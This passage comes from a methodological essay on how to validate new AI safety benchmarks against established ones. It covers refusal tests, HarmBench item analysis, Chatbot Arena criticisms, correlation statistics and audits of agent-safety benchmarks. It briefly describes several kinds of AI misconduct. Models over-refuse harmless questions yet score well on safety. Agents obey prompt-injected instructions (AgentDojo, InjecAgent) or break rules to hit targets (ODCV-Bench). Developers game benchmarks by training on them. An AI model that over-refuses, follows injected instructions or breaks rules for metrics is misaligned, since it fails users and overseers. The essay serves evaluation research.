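N's makers could say which of the four uses they had in mind, but they may not know what people do with their test. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks in industry or universities. The uses they intended were measuring progress, comparing models across the industry and, for one of them, holding developers to account. None of these is quite the same as standing in for an older test. Several of the interviewees didn't know whether anyone used their benchmarks in these ways, or at all. One, who had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, said, "We didn't really know how our benchmark was being used".

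The interviewees who worked in industry did need safety evaluations for consequential decisions, but they relied on internal testing rather than published benchmarks, with deliberate attacks on the model, logs of real use and feedback from users. We can't tell how common this is from five people recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts. Still, a benchmark's claim to inform release decisions is harder to accept when people who build such benchmarks rely on something else for their own release decisions.

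A developer that adopts N as a stand-in should therefore publish the claim along with the score, for example that N estimates E's failure rate to within two points for models similar to the 20. A customer or regulator who later wants a pass mark can then see that nobody has checked N for that use. Without such a statement, readers will decide for themselves what to use the score for. One of the interviewees thought that a safety benchmark score mainly allows a company to say "oh, my product is okay".

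## Checking whether the established benchmark can serve as the criterion

Every use of N except as a stand-in for E depends on E's quality. If a developer's only evidence for N is its agreement with E, then E's faults carry over to any safety ranking or release decision the developer bases on N.

High agreement can be a bad sign. Suppose E's scores correlate at 0.6 with how reliably models refuse harmful requests in general. A new test that measured this reliability perfectly would correlate with E at 0.6, while a test that shared E's errors might reach 0.95. A team choosing between the two by their agreement with E would pick the worse test.

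The developer can look for such faults before it runs N. It should find out what E's makers meant to measure, whether the items measure that one thing, which harms the items cover, whether E still distinguishes between current models, and whether developers have trained models on E.

### What the established benchmark is meant to measure

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, narrowed them down with keywords and an AI screener, and had 29 experts make the final selection and code it. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmark measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Definitions of alignment targets, such as "harmlessness", were often among them. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence that their benchmark measured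 what it was supposed to. About a third (35.2%) compared it with other benchmarks of similar things, and only 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

These percentages are somewhat uncertain, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also included only about 36 alignment benchmarks and left out tests that companies released without peer review. Still, a developer can't assume that somebody validated E just because it appeared at a good conference.

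Even when a refusal test is clearly labeled, it can be unclear what the test measures. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a new safety test, also includes harmless questions that sound risky. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones (rank correlation 0.84). Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of the harmless questions. If E has no harmless questions, its score may largely reflect a general reluctance to answer.

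A yes-or-no refusal score also cannot record partial answers. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave biology questions to 18 leading models, and nine of them partly answered questions about research with both beneficial and harmful uses. The study concludes that the refusal rate is a misleading proxy for safety, because ranking models by how often they refuse can give the reverse of their ranking by how well they distinguish dangerous questions from harmless ones.

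The developer should therefore look for E's rules on both points. Its choice of refusal test for E matters a great deal, since *SSP-Bench*'s rank correlations with individual older refusal tests ranged from −0.06 to 0.68.

### Whether the items measure one thing

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter et al., 2026) examined HarmBench, a well-known collection of requests that a model should refuse. It used data from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that runs models through five safety benchmarks and averages the results. On three of the four benchmarks that seemed to target refusal, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every item. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67% and was the only one with enough variation to study item by item.

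The data covered 81 models and 398 items. Of these, 199 are direct requests, 99 place the request in a longer scenario, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. Two AI judges had graded every response on a five-point scale, and the team counted a response as a pass only if both judges gave it the top grade.

If a single tendency to refuse lies behind the scores, then one number per model should be enough to predict which items it passes, once the properties of each item are known. The team tested this with item response theory, in a form that allows for several traits:

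$$P(\text{model } i \text{ passes item } j) = \sigma\left(\sum_{k=1}^{d} a_{jk}(\theta_{ik}-b_{jk})\right)$$

Here $\theta_{ik}$ is the model's level on trait $k$ (a "latent dimension"), $b_{jk}$ is the item's difficulty on that trait, $a_{jk}$ is how strongly the item depends on it, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. Reading HarmBench as a single score requires $d = 1$.

Stewart and colleagues fitted the formula to 80% of the responses and predicted the other 20%, using five random splits. They tried one to ten traits without specifying which items belonged together. They also tried two versions with fixed groups of items, one based on the three types of request and the other on HarmBench's seven categories of harm. Their main measure was log-loss, which is lower when predictions are better. The last column converts log-loss into the probability that a forecaster with the same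 log-loss would typically have given to the actual outcome.

| Version | Traits | Log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trait, formula above | 1 | 0.470 | 63% |
| One trait, best variant | 1 | 0.322 | 72% |
| Several traits, no fixed groups | 2–10 | 0.282–0.287 | 75% |
| Three types of request | 3 | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven categories of harm | 7 | 0.255 | 77% |

Several traits predicted the hidden responses far better than one trait did under the same formula, but the one-trait result of 0.470 probably exaggerates the gap. A simpler one-trait version, which treats all items as equally sharp, reached 0.330. Since this version is a special case of the formula that got 0.470, the procedure seems to have fitted that formula badly. The fairer comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258, a smaller difference that still appeared in all five splits. It is unclear how many traits there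 are, because three and seven predict about equally well.

The copyright items stand out most. Levels on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, while copyright correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues explain that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on what a model memorized in training, which has little to do with whether it judges a request to be harmful. When they removed these items, two traits still predicted slightly better than one (0.278 against 0.293). HarmBench without copyright is therefore much closer to a test of one thing, and they don't regard the remaining difference as proof of two separate constructs.

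Their other test compared models from different developers. If refusal alone determines the responses, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same overall refusal ability should be equally likely to pass any given item. The team sorted 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models into three bands of ability and compared them within each band. On 13 of the 398 items, the two companies' models differed more than chance would explain, judging by 5,000 datasets simulated without developer differences. When the team matched models on their ability with the relevant type of request instead of their overall ability, only one item still showed such a difference.

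One would expect this if the total mixes traits on which the two companies' models have different strengths. But the matching relies on the same items it tests, so it may also have hidden real differences between the companies. The sample of 32 related models is also small. Both tests depend on HELM's AI judges and strict pass rule, and HarmBench's original scoring might give different results.

When HarmBench serves as E, a correlation with its total score is hard to interpret because the total mixes three traits. Suppose the total is an average of these traits, weighted by their numbers of items, and models vary equally on each. Given the correlations above, a test made up only of copyright requests could then correlate with the total at about 0.72. Its developer might well present that figure as good evidence that the test measures refusal of dangerous requests. The developer can avoid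 this mistake by comparing N with each part of E separately.

### Whether it covers the harms that matter

A benchmark can measure one thing well and still omit the harm that most worries the developer. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) looks for such gaps using the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. The code lists abilities and tendencies that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess, and names four broad risks.

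The team collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU (a large set of exam questions) and BBQ (a test of social bias). They compared an AI model's labels with those of human experts on 597 questions and found good agreement, then used the model to assign each question to the code's categories. The code does not specify which categories belong to which risk, so the team matched them itself.

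| Risk | Questions linked to it | Questions on the most dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm | 3,396 | 17 on knowledge of such threats |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 31 on offensive cyber abilities |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0 on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

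The large number for manipulation comes mostly from questions that the team linked to false statements and bias. These include most of MMLU, because the team treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a kind of hallucination. For loss of control, 813 of the 844 questions concern a model's agreement with human values, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories. A check on 597 questions can't confirm counts as small as 17, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain an imbalance this large.

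The zeros don't necessarily apply to E, because none of the six benchmarks is a refusal test. HarmBench, for example, is a refusal test with 56 items on chemical or biological harm and 67 on cybercrime. But those items show whether a model declines to help, and the code also requires developers to find out what a model can do.

The developer can count E's items in the same way, starting from its own list of harms. If E has no items on a risk, agreement with E is no evidence about that risk, however high the correlation. Suppose 20 of N's 200 items test whether a model hides its actions from the people supervising it, and E has no such items. Those 20 items may be the best reason to adopt N, but they will probably lower its correlation with E. N's makers therefore have an incentive to delete them if they want the highest possible agreement. The developer should score such items separately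 and look for other evidence that they work.

### Whether it still separates models, and whether they have trained on it

The three HELM datasets with pass rates above 90% are saturated, meaning the models' scores are bunched near the top. On a 100-item test, a model that would pass 93% of such items in the long run can easily score anywhere from 88% to 98%. If most of the 20 models are about that good, their order on E is largely luck, and we can't expect N to reproduce it.

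Choosing a recent benchmark doesn't avoid the problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that rated 29 of them as highly or very highly saturated. The share was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% among those less than two years old. Saturation also depends on the models being tested. The three HELM datasets may still separate weaker models, so the developer should check the spread of E's scores among the kind of models to be evaluated.

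Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) included this check in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*. They studied benchmarks for methods that stop a classifier from relying on misleading cues, such as the water behind a water bird. Before checking whether two benchmarks agreed, they required each to give clearly different scores to different methods.

A good spread is necessary for a benchmark to serve as the criterion, but it is not sufficient. Two of the benchmarks that Bell and colleagues compared had similarly wide spreads, yet the best method on one was the second worst on the other.

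Training on E's items can produce high scores that don't carry over to other requests. Bean and colleagues consider some of this likely even when developers act in good faith. Test questions end up in training data, and developers keep techniques that happen to improve scores on popular benchmarks. With refusal tests, this problem is hard to distinguish from legitimate training, because developers are supposed to train models to refuse harmful requests. The problem arises when a model learns to refuse E's published requests and similar ones, but not other harmful requests.

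Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items private. If E has no private items, the developer can write a few hundred new ones to the same specification and compare each model's failure rates on the old and new items. A model that fails 3% of the published items and 12% of the new ones has probably benefited from exposure to E. If only some companies' models show such a gap, E's ranking partly reflects who trained on it. A sound N would then rank the models differently, and the developer should not count that difference against N.

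### Popularity as a substitute for validation

Many benchmark developers have chosen their criterion because it is widely used. The clearest example is Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can enter a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the votes into scores, and the gap between two models' scores gives the chance that users will prefer one to the other.

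Several new benchmarks have reported their correlation with the Arena's scores. *MixEval* (2024) reported the highest correlation of all the benchmarks it compared. *LiveBench* (2024) reported 0.91. *Auto-Arena* (2024) reported 0.92 on nine models and called the Arena's scores a "trustworthy indicator" of human preferences and general capabilities. *Decentralized Arena* (2025) also reported its correlation with the Arena's scores.

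In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) acknowledged more candidly that the Arena is not a true gold standard, given its opaque data collection and possible biases. They used it anyway because they had nothing better and others did the same. On their 23 models, all of the existing benchmarks correlated less with the Arena than their makers had reported when they released them.

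*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) is the most detailed criticism of the Arena. It analysed two million votes on 243 models and found that a few large companies could privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 30%. In an experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a separate test built from similar requests. The team disclosed that several members worked for Cohere, which competes on the Arena.

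LMArena responded in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It wrote that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that this policy had been public since March 2024. It estimated that picking the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points to a score, enough to win 52% of votes against an equal model, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. It also objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and 500 fixed questions, so gains on it don't show gains on the Arena.

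LMArena has a good point about ArenaHard. Fresh votes should remove the part of the advantage that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from choosing the version that best suits the taste of the Arena's voters, since the new votes come from the same kind of people. The software developer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first response, on social media, skipped the issue of companies hiding their weaker results. The later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* still makes that charge.

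The site, now called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model, and it keeps a public list of retired models. Companies may still test several unreleased versions and see the results privately.

Other weaknesses don't depend on how the operators behave. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the order at the top. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, November 2026) showed that people could manipulate any ranking of this kind that is open to the public, even if its operators run it fairly.

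Even a perfectly run Arena would be a poor criterion for a safety benchmark that measures refusal. Voters choose the answer they like better, and someone who asks for something harmful may well prefer the model that provides it. The Arena's popularity doesn't make it a better criterion, just as the 1978 guidelines don't accept a hiring test's reputation as evidence of its validity.

### When a flawed criterion is still useful

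Nobody could validate a safety benchmark if the criterion had to be flawless. An imperfect criterion can be defended on the grounds that two tests with different faults can agree only because of what they both measure correctly. Early thermometers' agreement with touch was evidence that they measured temperature, because the errors of touch had nothing to do with mercury.

The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let $r_{ET}$ and $r_{NT}$ be the correlations of E and N with the models' true tendency to refuse. If the two tests' errors are unrelated, then

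$$r_{NE} = r_{NT}\,r_{ET}.$$

If the established benchmark E correlates with the true tendency at $r_{ET} = 0.7$, the new benchmark N correlates with E at 0.6, and the two benchmarks' errors are uncorrelated, then N's correlation with the true tendency is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. N would then probably be a better measure than E. Without the assumption that the errors are uncorrelated, N's correlation with the true tendency could be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.99. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether that assumption holds. It also depends on $r_{ET}$, which nobody has measured for a safety benchmark.

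*LiveBench* gives an example of benchmarks with different faults. Two GPT-4 models did much better on Arena-Hard than on LiveBench, which the paper attributes to Arena-Hard's use of GPT-4 as its judge. It also suggests that some Gemini models did better on the Arena because voters liked their style. To reduce the effect of style, Liu and colleagues used a version of the Arena's ranking that adjusts for it.

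These explanations are plausible, but LiveBench offers them after the fact, and almost any disagreement can be explained that way. The developer would have a stronger case if it wrote down E's faults and predicted where N should disagree before comparing the results. For example, if E is HarmBench and N has no copyright items, N should agree better with HarmBench's direct requests than with its copyright items. If it doesn't, the developer has misunderstood at least one of the tests.

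Knowing about a fault in E helps less when E lacks the information needed to correct it. The developer can set aside the copyright items or adjust for style, but it cannot use E to rank models that all score 99%, or to learn about a harm that none of its items cover.

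## Measuring agreement between the two benchmarks

Once the developer has decided that E is good enough to serve as the criterion, it can run E and N on the same 20 models and compare the results. In this example, the two sets of failure rates correlate at 0.85. Other reasonable choices of models, criterion benchmark or correlation coefficient could have produced a quite different number.

Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, measured how much these choices matter. They compared dozens of widely used benchmarks with scores for over 200 models in total. When they made the choices arbitrarily, as benchmark builders often do, the measured agreement had a standard deviation of 0.31 across repeated comparisons of the same kind. Following their recommendations reduced it to 0.10. They recommend comparing a new benchmark with an average of several references,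 using at least ten randomly chosen models, judging the result against how well other benchmarks agree, and reporting agreement among closely ranked models as well as over the whole panel. They also released BenchBench, a software package for this procedure.

Most of their benchmarks measured general ability, so the exact figures may not hold for safety tests. But a safety team has to make the same choices.

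### Choosing the model panel

Perlitz and colleagues found that the correlation between two benchmarks varied with the models included. With the smallest panels of models, the standard deviation of the correlation could be nearly 0.25. The correlation between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99.

Ten models is a bare minimum. *RSI Arena* (2026) compared benchmark scores with people's ratings of ten models, and it treats any rank correlation between −0.65 and 0.65 as possibly due to chance.

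The developer in the example wants to use N on its own next models, which will probably be among the strongest. A random sample of all available models is sensible for a general claim about the two benchmarks, but it may contain few models that strong. The developer should make sure the panel has enough of them, and leave out any model whose E scores N's makers used while building N.

The panel should also include models from several developers. Models from one developer often share training data, a base model and a method of safety training. Once we know how four of them score on both tests, we can largely predict the fifth model's scores, so that model adds little evidence about whether the tests agree.

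Including several models from one developer can change the sign of the correlation between two benchmarks, because models that share an approach to safety training can score alike. *SSP-Bench* compared its own safety scores for 24 models with those from aiXamine, an established leaderboard that averages nine safety tests. Five of the 24 were Qwen 3.5 models, with between 4 and 122 billion parameters. Despite the difference in size, all five scored 85–87% on aiXamine and about 99% on SSP-Bench. The correlation across all 24 models was −0.25. Without the five Qwen models, the correlation calculated from the published scores is 0.33.

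Choosing models from different companies helps, but it doesn't make them fully independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

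These were knowledge questions, and the results might differ for refusals. But developers can hardly rule out hidden links between models when they don't know what data other companies trained on.

### Choosing one or several references

Perlitz and colleagues also varied the reference benchmark, sampling 20 models each time. AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, had a rank correlation of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench. Both are plausible references, so a team that wanted to present AlpacaEval favourably could have picked the Arena without giving readers a reason to object.

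They solve this by averaging the reference benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculate the share of other models that a given model beats, then average these win rates across benchmarks. This makes tests with different scales comparable and reduces the influence of any one odd benchmark. This step alone reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.23.

Averaging references helps only if they measure the same thing. Of the nine tests that aiXamine averages, seven check whether a model refuses harmful requests and two check whether its output contains harmful language. SSP-Bench's ranking was essentially uncorrelated with the average of all nine (Kendall correlation −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to 0.36). Its correlation with the average of the seven refusal tests alone was 0.67 (0.48 to 0.84).

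*SSP-Bench* attributes the near-zero result to the mixture of constructs. The mixture probably explains a large part of the result, but the choice of models also contributed. The same nine-test average correlated with SSP-Bench at 0.47 on ten of the models, none of them from the Qwen family.

Whether the developer needs several references depends on what it claims. If it claims only that N is a cheaper substitute for E, then E is the right reference, and averaging E with other tests would measure something else. If it claims that N measures refusal, agreement with several independently built refusal tests is much better evidence than agreement with E alone. The developer should choose these tests before it sees N's results. It should also check how they score responses, because an average of five tests that use the same AI judge still contains that judge's biases.

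### Choosing a coefficient

The three common coefficients measure different things. Pearson's $r$ uses the scores themselves. If model $i$ fails a share $x_i$ of N's items and $y_i$ of E's, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages over the panel, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}.$$

Pearson's $r$ is high when models that are well above average on one test are also well above average on the other, by proportionate amounts. A single extreme model can dominate it. If 19 models have unrelated scores on the two tests, and a twentieth is six standard deviations worse than their average on both, $r$ is about 0.64.

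Spearman's $\rho$ is Pearson's coefficient applied to ranks. Without ties, it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests and $n$ is the number of models. The extreme model would now simply rank last on both tests, however bad it is.

Kendall's $\tau$ counts pairs. With $C$ pairs of models that both tests put in the same order and $D$ pairs that they put in opposite orders,

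$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is another way to express the pairwise accuracy that Zhu and colleagues used for their AI-written benchmarks. Their best benchmark ordered 69% of pairs correctly, which corresponds to a $\tau$ of 0.38.

Kendall's coefficient is usually lower than Pearson's or Spearman's. If scores on both tests are roughly bell-shaped, a Pearson correlation of 0.85 goes with a Spearman correlation of about 0.84 and a Kendall correlation of about 0.65. *SSP-Bench* reported nearly the same values (0.84, 0.82 and 0.65) when it compared its test of excessive refusal with an older one. The two tests put 82% of 190 pairs in the same order. Perlitz and colleagues found a similar gap, with Pearson's coefficient about 0.2 higher than Kendall's across their benchmarks.

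Kendall's tau is the most informative for a developer that wants to rank models, because it converts directly into the number of model pairs that the two benchmarks rank in opposite orders, about 33 of the 190 in the running case. Pearson's correlation suits a developer that wants to predict E's scores from N's, as long as the developer also checks whether the two sets of scores agree in level.

### Deciding what counts as high agreement

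Researchers often judge a correlation by a fixed cut-off. Perlitz and colleagues cite one study that required 0.8 for both score and rank correlations, and another that required 0.7 for rank correlations. The developer's Pearson coefficient of 0.85 would meet the first study's cut-off, but Kendall's coefficient for the same data would fall below both.

They suggest a cut-off based on data instead. The developer calculates how well other benchmarks in the field correlate with the same reference. It then subtracts the average of these correlations from N's correlation and divides by their standard deviation. If the result is above −1, N counts as agreeing with the reference.

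This makes it harder to get a favourable verdict just by switching coefficients, but the threshold is low. If the correlations are roughly bell-shaped, about 84% of existing benchmarks would pass. The method also only compares N with other benchmarks, so in a field where the established tests barely agree with one another, N could pass with a correlation near zero. A developer that needs N to reproduce E's ranking should decide in advance how many reversed pairs it can tolerate, regardless of other benchmarks' results.

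The conference version of the study, *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, again concludes that overlooked choices can significantly change the results. Not all researchers have followed the advice. In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) rate benchmarks partly by their average Kendall correlation with others in the same field. They use fixed cut-offs, counting an average above 0.7 as high and one below 0.4 as low. Eleven of their 15 benchmarks scored high on this measure.

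That is less impressive than it sounds, because Qian and colleagues used 11 models from only four families, with sizes from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Almost any test of ability would rank the largest of these models above the smallest. They also measured how well each benchmark separates models, which is an improvement on using correlation alone. AIME 2024, a set of mathematics competition problems, had the lowest agreement of the 15 (0.52) but the highest overall quality score, largely because it separated the models so well, so its low agreement with the other benchmarks was not a reason to discard it.

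### Estimating uncertainty from the number of models

The 20 models are a sample, and another 20 would have given a different correlation. The usual way to estimate how different is Fisher's transformation, which converts $r$ into a quantity with a nearly bell-shaped distribution:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}.$$

For $r = 0.85$, $z$ is 1.256. With 20 models the standard error is 0.243, so the 95% interval for $z$ is 1.256 ± 0.475, or 0.781 to 1.731. Converting these limits back gives an interval for $r$ of about 0.65 to 0.94. Squaring those limits shows that E and N could share between about 43% and 88% of their variation.

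| Independent models | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.85 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.13 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.47 to 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.65 to 0.94 |
| 80 | 0.78 to 0.90 |

The formula assumes roughly bell-shaped scores and independent models. If the 20 models were five groups of four identical models, the first row of the table would apply. Models in a real family are not identical, so the right interval probably lies between the first and third rows. Adding more versions of the same models would narrow the calculated interval without adding much evidence.

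To account for this, the team can resample developers instead of models. It draws developers at random, with replacement, until it has as many as in the original sample. It includes all of a developer's models each time that developer is drawn, recalculates the correlation, and repeats the process thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. With only about eight developers, even this interval is a rough estimate. A simpler way to check whether the result depends on one company's models is to leave out one developer at a time and report the lowest and highest correlations.

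### Allowing for unreliable scores

Two tests can measure exactly the same thing and still correlate below 1, because each score contains random error. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, apply the standard theory of such errors to language models. They define a test's reliability as the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true differences between models:

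$$\text{reliability} = 1 - \frac{\sigma_{\text{error}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{observed}}^2}.$$

Part of the error comes from the choice of items. On a 200-item N, the score of a model that would fail 20% of such items in the long run has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. If the standard deviation of the 20 models' scores is 10 points, this error makes up about 8% of the variance, so the reliability is about 0.92. Other sources of error, such as an AI judge that scores the same response differently on repeated runs, would lower it.

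A team can estimate the error from items by splitting N's items into two random halves and correlating the models' scores on them. Each half is shorter than the full test, so its score is noisier. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this by estimating the reliability of the full test as $2h/(1+h)$, where $h$ is the correlation between the halves. The team can estimate the error from the judge by having it score the same responses twice. Xiao and colleagues treat the two estimates separately because the errors have different remedies. More items would help reduce the first error, while reducing the second may require a better judge or scoring each response several times.

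If $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation that error-free scores would have, the observed correlation is on average

$$r_{NE} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_N \times \text{reliability}_E}.$$

Because $r_{\text{true}}$ cannot exceed 1, the square root is the highest correlation the developer can expect to observe. If both tests have a reliability of 0.9, that maximum is 0.90. The observed correlation of 0.85 is then close to the maximum, and the estimated correlation between error-free scores is 0.85/0.90, or about 0.94.

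The corrected correlation helps in deciding whether N and E measure the same thing. It does not help a developer that wants to use N as a stand-in for E, because the developer will rely on N's actual scores, which include measurement error. The correction can also exaggerate agreement if the team underestimates the reliability, and it does not reduce the uncertainty from the small panel. Dividing both ends of the earlier interval by 0.90 gives 0.73 to 1.04, which extends past the maximum possible correlation of 1. A paper that reports the corrected correlation should therefore report the uncorrected one too.

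### Agreement among similar models

Two benchmarks are more likely to agree when the models tested differ widely in safety. Nearly any two refusal tests will rank a model with extensive safety training as safer than one with none. The developer probably cares more about whether the tests rank the best models in the same order.

Range restriction has the same effect here as in hiring, and the same formula applies. If $k$ is the standard deviation of E's scores among the top models divided by the standard deviation over the whole panel, the correlation among the top models is

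$$r_{\text{top}} = \frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+k^2r^2}}.$$

With $r = 0.85$ and $k = 0.4$, this gives 0.34/0.627, or about 0.54. At that correlation, the two tests would rank nearly one in three pairs of top models in opposite orders. Conversely, a team that starts with a correlation of 0.54 among strong models can raise it to 0.85 by adding enough weak ones, without changing either test.

Perlitz and colleagues found that benchmarks agreed less about models with neighbouring ranks than about the same number of randomly chosen models. When they divided models into tiers, the average Kendall correlation was just below 0.5 in the bottom tier, below 0.2 in the middle and about 0.3 at the top. Noise explains some of the lower agreement, because the same error makes up a larger share of the variation when models' scores are close together.

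They recommend reporting correlations for groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models. The developer in the example can do this only roughly. If eight of its 20 models are in the top group and N and E correlate at 0.54 across those eight, the 95% interval runs from −0.26 to 0.90. The developer therefore cannot tell whether N and E rank its strongest competitors in nearly the same order or are unrelated among them. The formula for $r_{\text{top}}$ cannot replace this measurement because it assumes even scatter, which may not hold near the top. Testing more strong models would help far more than adding weak ones.

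### Four agent-safety benchmarks and 12 models

Two studies from 2026 apply some of these methods to safety tests for agents, meaning AI models that act through tools such as email or a web browser. The earlier study, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues), compares 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks for its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, which is called prompt injection. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet a performance target.

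They compared all four rankings at once using Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 when four rankings are unrelated. They got 0.10 over the 11 models with complete results, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of benchmarks. After correcting for six comparisons, they found no significant correlation between any pair of benchmarks. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo.

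A model can refuse harmful requests from its user and still follow hidden instructions, so we shouldn't expect AgentHarm and AgentDojo to agree. Li and colleagues conclude that the choice of benchmark can lead to contradictory judgments about safety, which is true if someone treats each score as a measure of safety in general.

The most relevant comparison for concurrent validity is between AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which both test prompt injection. But ten of the 12 models had an attack success rate of exactly zero on InjecAgent, even in the harder of its two settings. Because InjecAgent scores varied so little between models, the comparison provides little evidence about whether the two benchmarks agree.

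### The July 2026 audit

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) extended this work in July in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, with up to 22 models from nine developers. They kept AgentHarm, AgentDojo and InjecAgent and replaced ODCV-Bench with R-Judge, in which a model judges whether an agent's recorded actions are unsafe. They asked whether a developer choosing a model could use one of these scores in place of another.

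Only five models completed AgentDojo, too few for either study to check whether it agrees with InjecAgent. These are the only two of the agent benchmarks that test the same kind of attack. Enough models completed the other three benchmarks for a comparison. For R-Judge, the table reports specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly calls harmless.

| Pair | Models | Spearman correlation | Range when leaving out one developer |
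|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge and InjecAgent | 21 | 0.30 | 0.03 to 0.48 |
| R-Judge and AgentHarm | 18 | 0.02 | −0.22 to 0.39 |
| InjecAgent and AgentHarm | 19 | −0.33 | −0.51 to −0.23 |

The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm in the second row is 0.02 with 18 models, but it was −0.64 earlier in the project, with seven. The earlier figure suggested a trade-off between recognizing harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks, though this was probably due to chance. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other, which is about what one would expect from two unrelated tests.

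The correlation between R-Judge specificity and scores on MMLU, the set of exam questions, also fell, from 0.85 across the first nine models to 0.16 across 20.

Noise in the items probably doesn't explain the disagreements between the benchmarks. The team estimated split-half reliabilities of at least 0.96 for R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. However, it ran each model only once, so these estimates don't include variation between runs.

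Results for individual models suggest better explanations. Of the 18 models that completed all three benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm (0.89 out of 1) but had the lowest specificity on R-Judge (0.04) and one of the lowest scores on InjecAgent (0.32). AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a small model may score well because it can't complete the tasks. Llama-3.1-8B also gave usable output on only 116 of InjecAgent's 300 items. Counting the other 184 as successful attacks would lower its InjecAgent score to 0.12, and counting them as safe would raise it to 0.74.

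#### A score that rewards a useless judge

The audit also found a problem with R-Judge's official score, called F1. It combines precision (the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that it catches):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

A program that answers "unsafe" every time has perfect recall. Its precision is the share of records that are unsafe, 301 of 571, or 0.527, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527/1.527, or 0.690. Five of the 21 real models in the comparison scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all five could tell unsafe records from harmless ones to some extent. Another model, o3-mini, correctly recognized 97% of harmless records, but its F1 was only 0.702.

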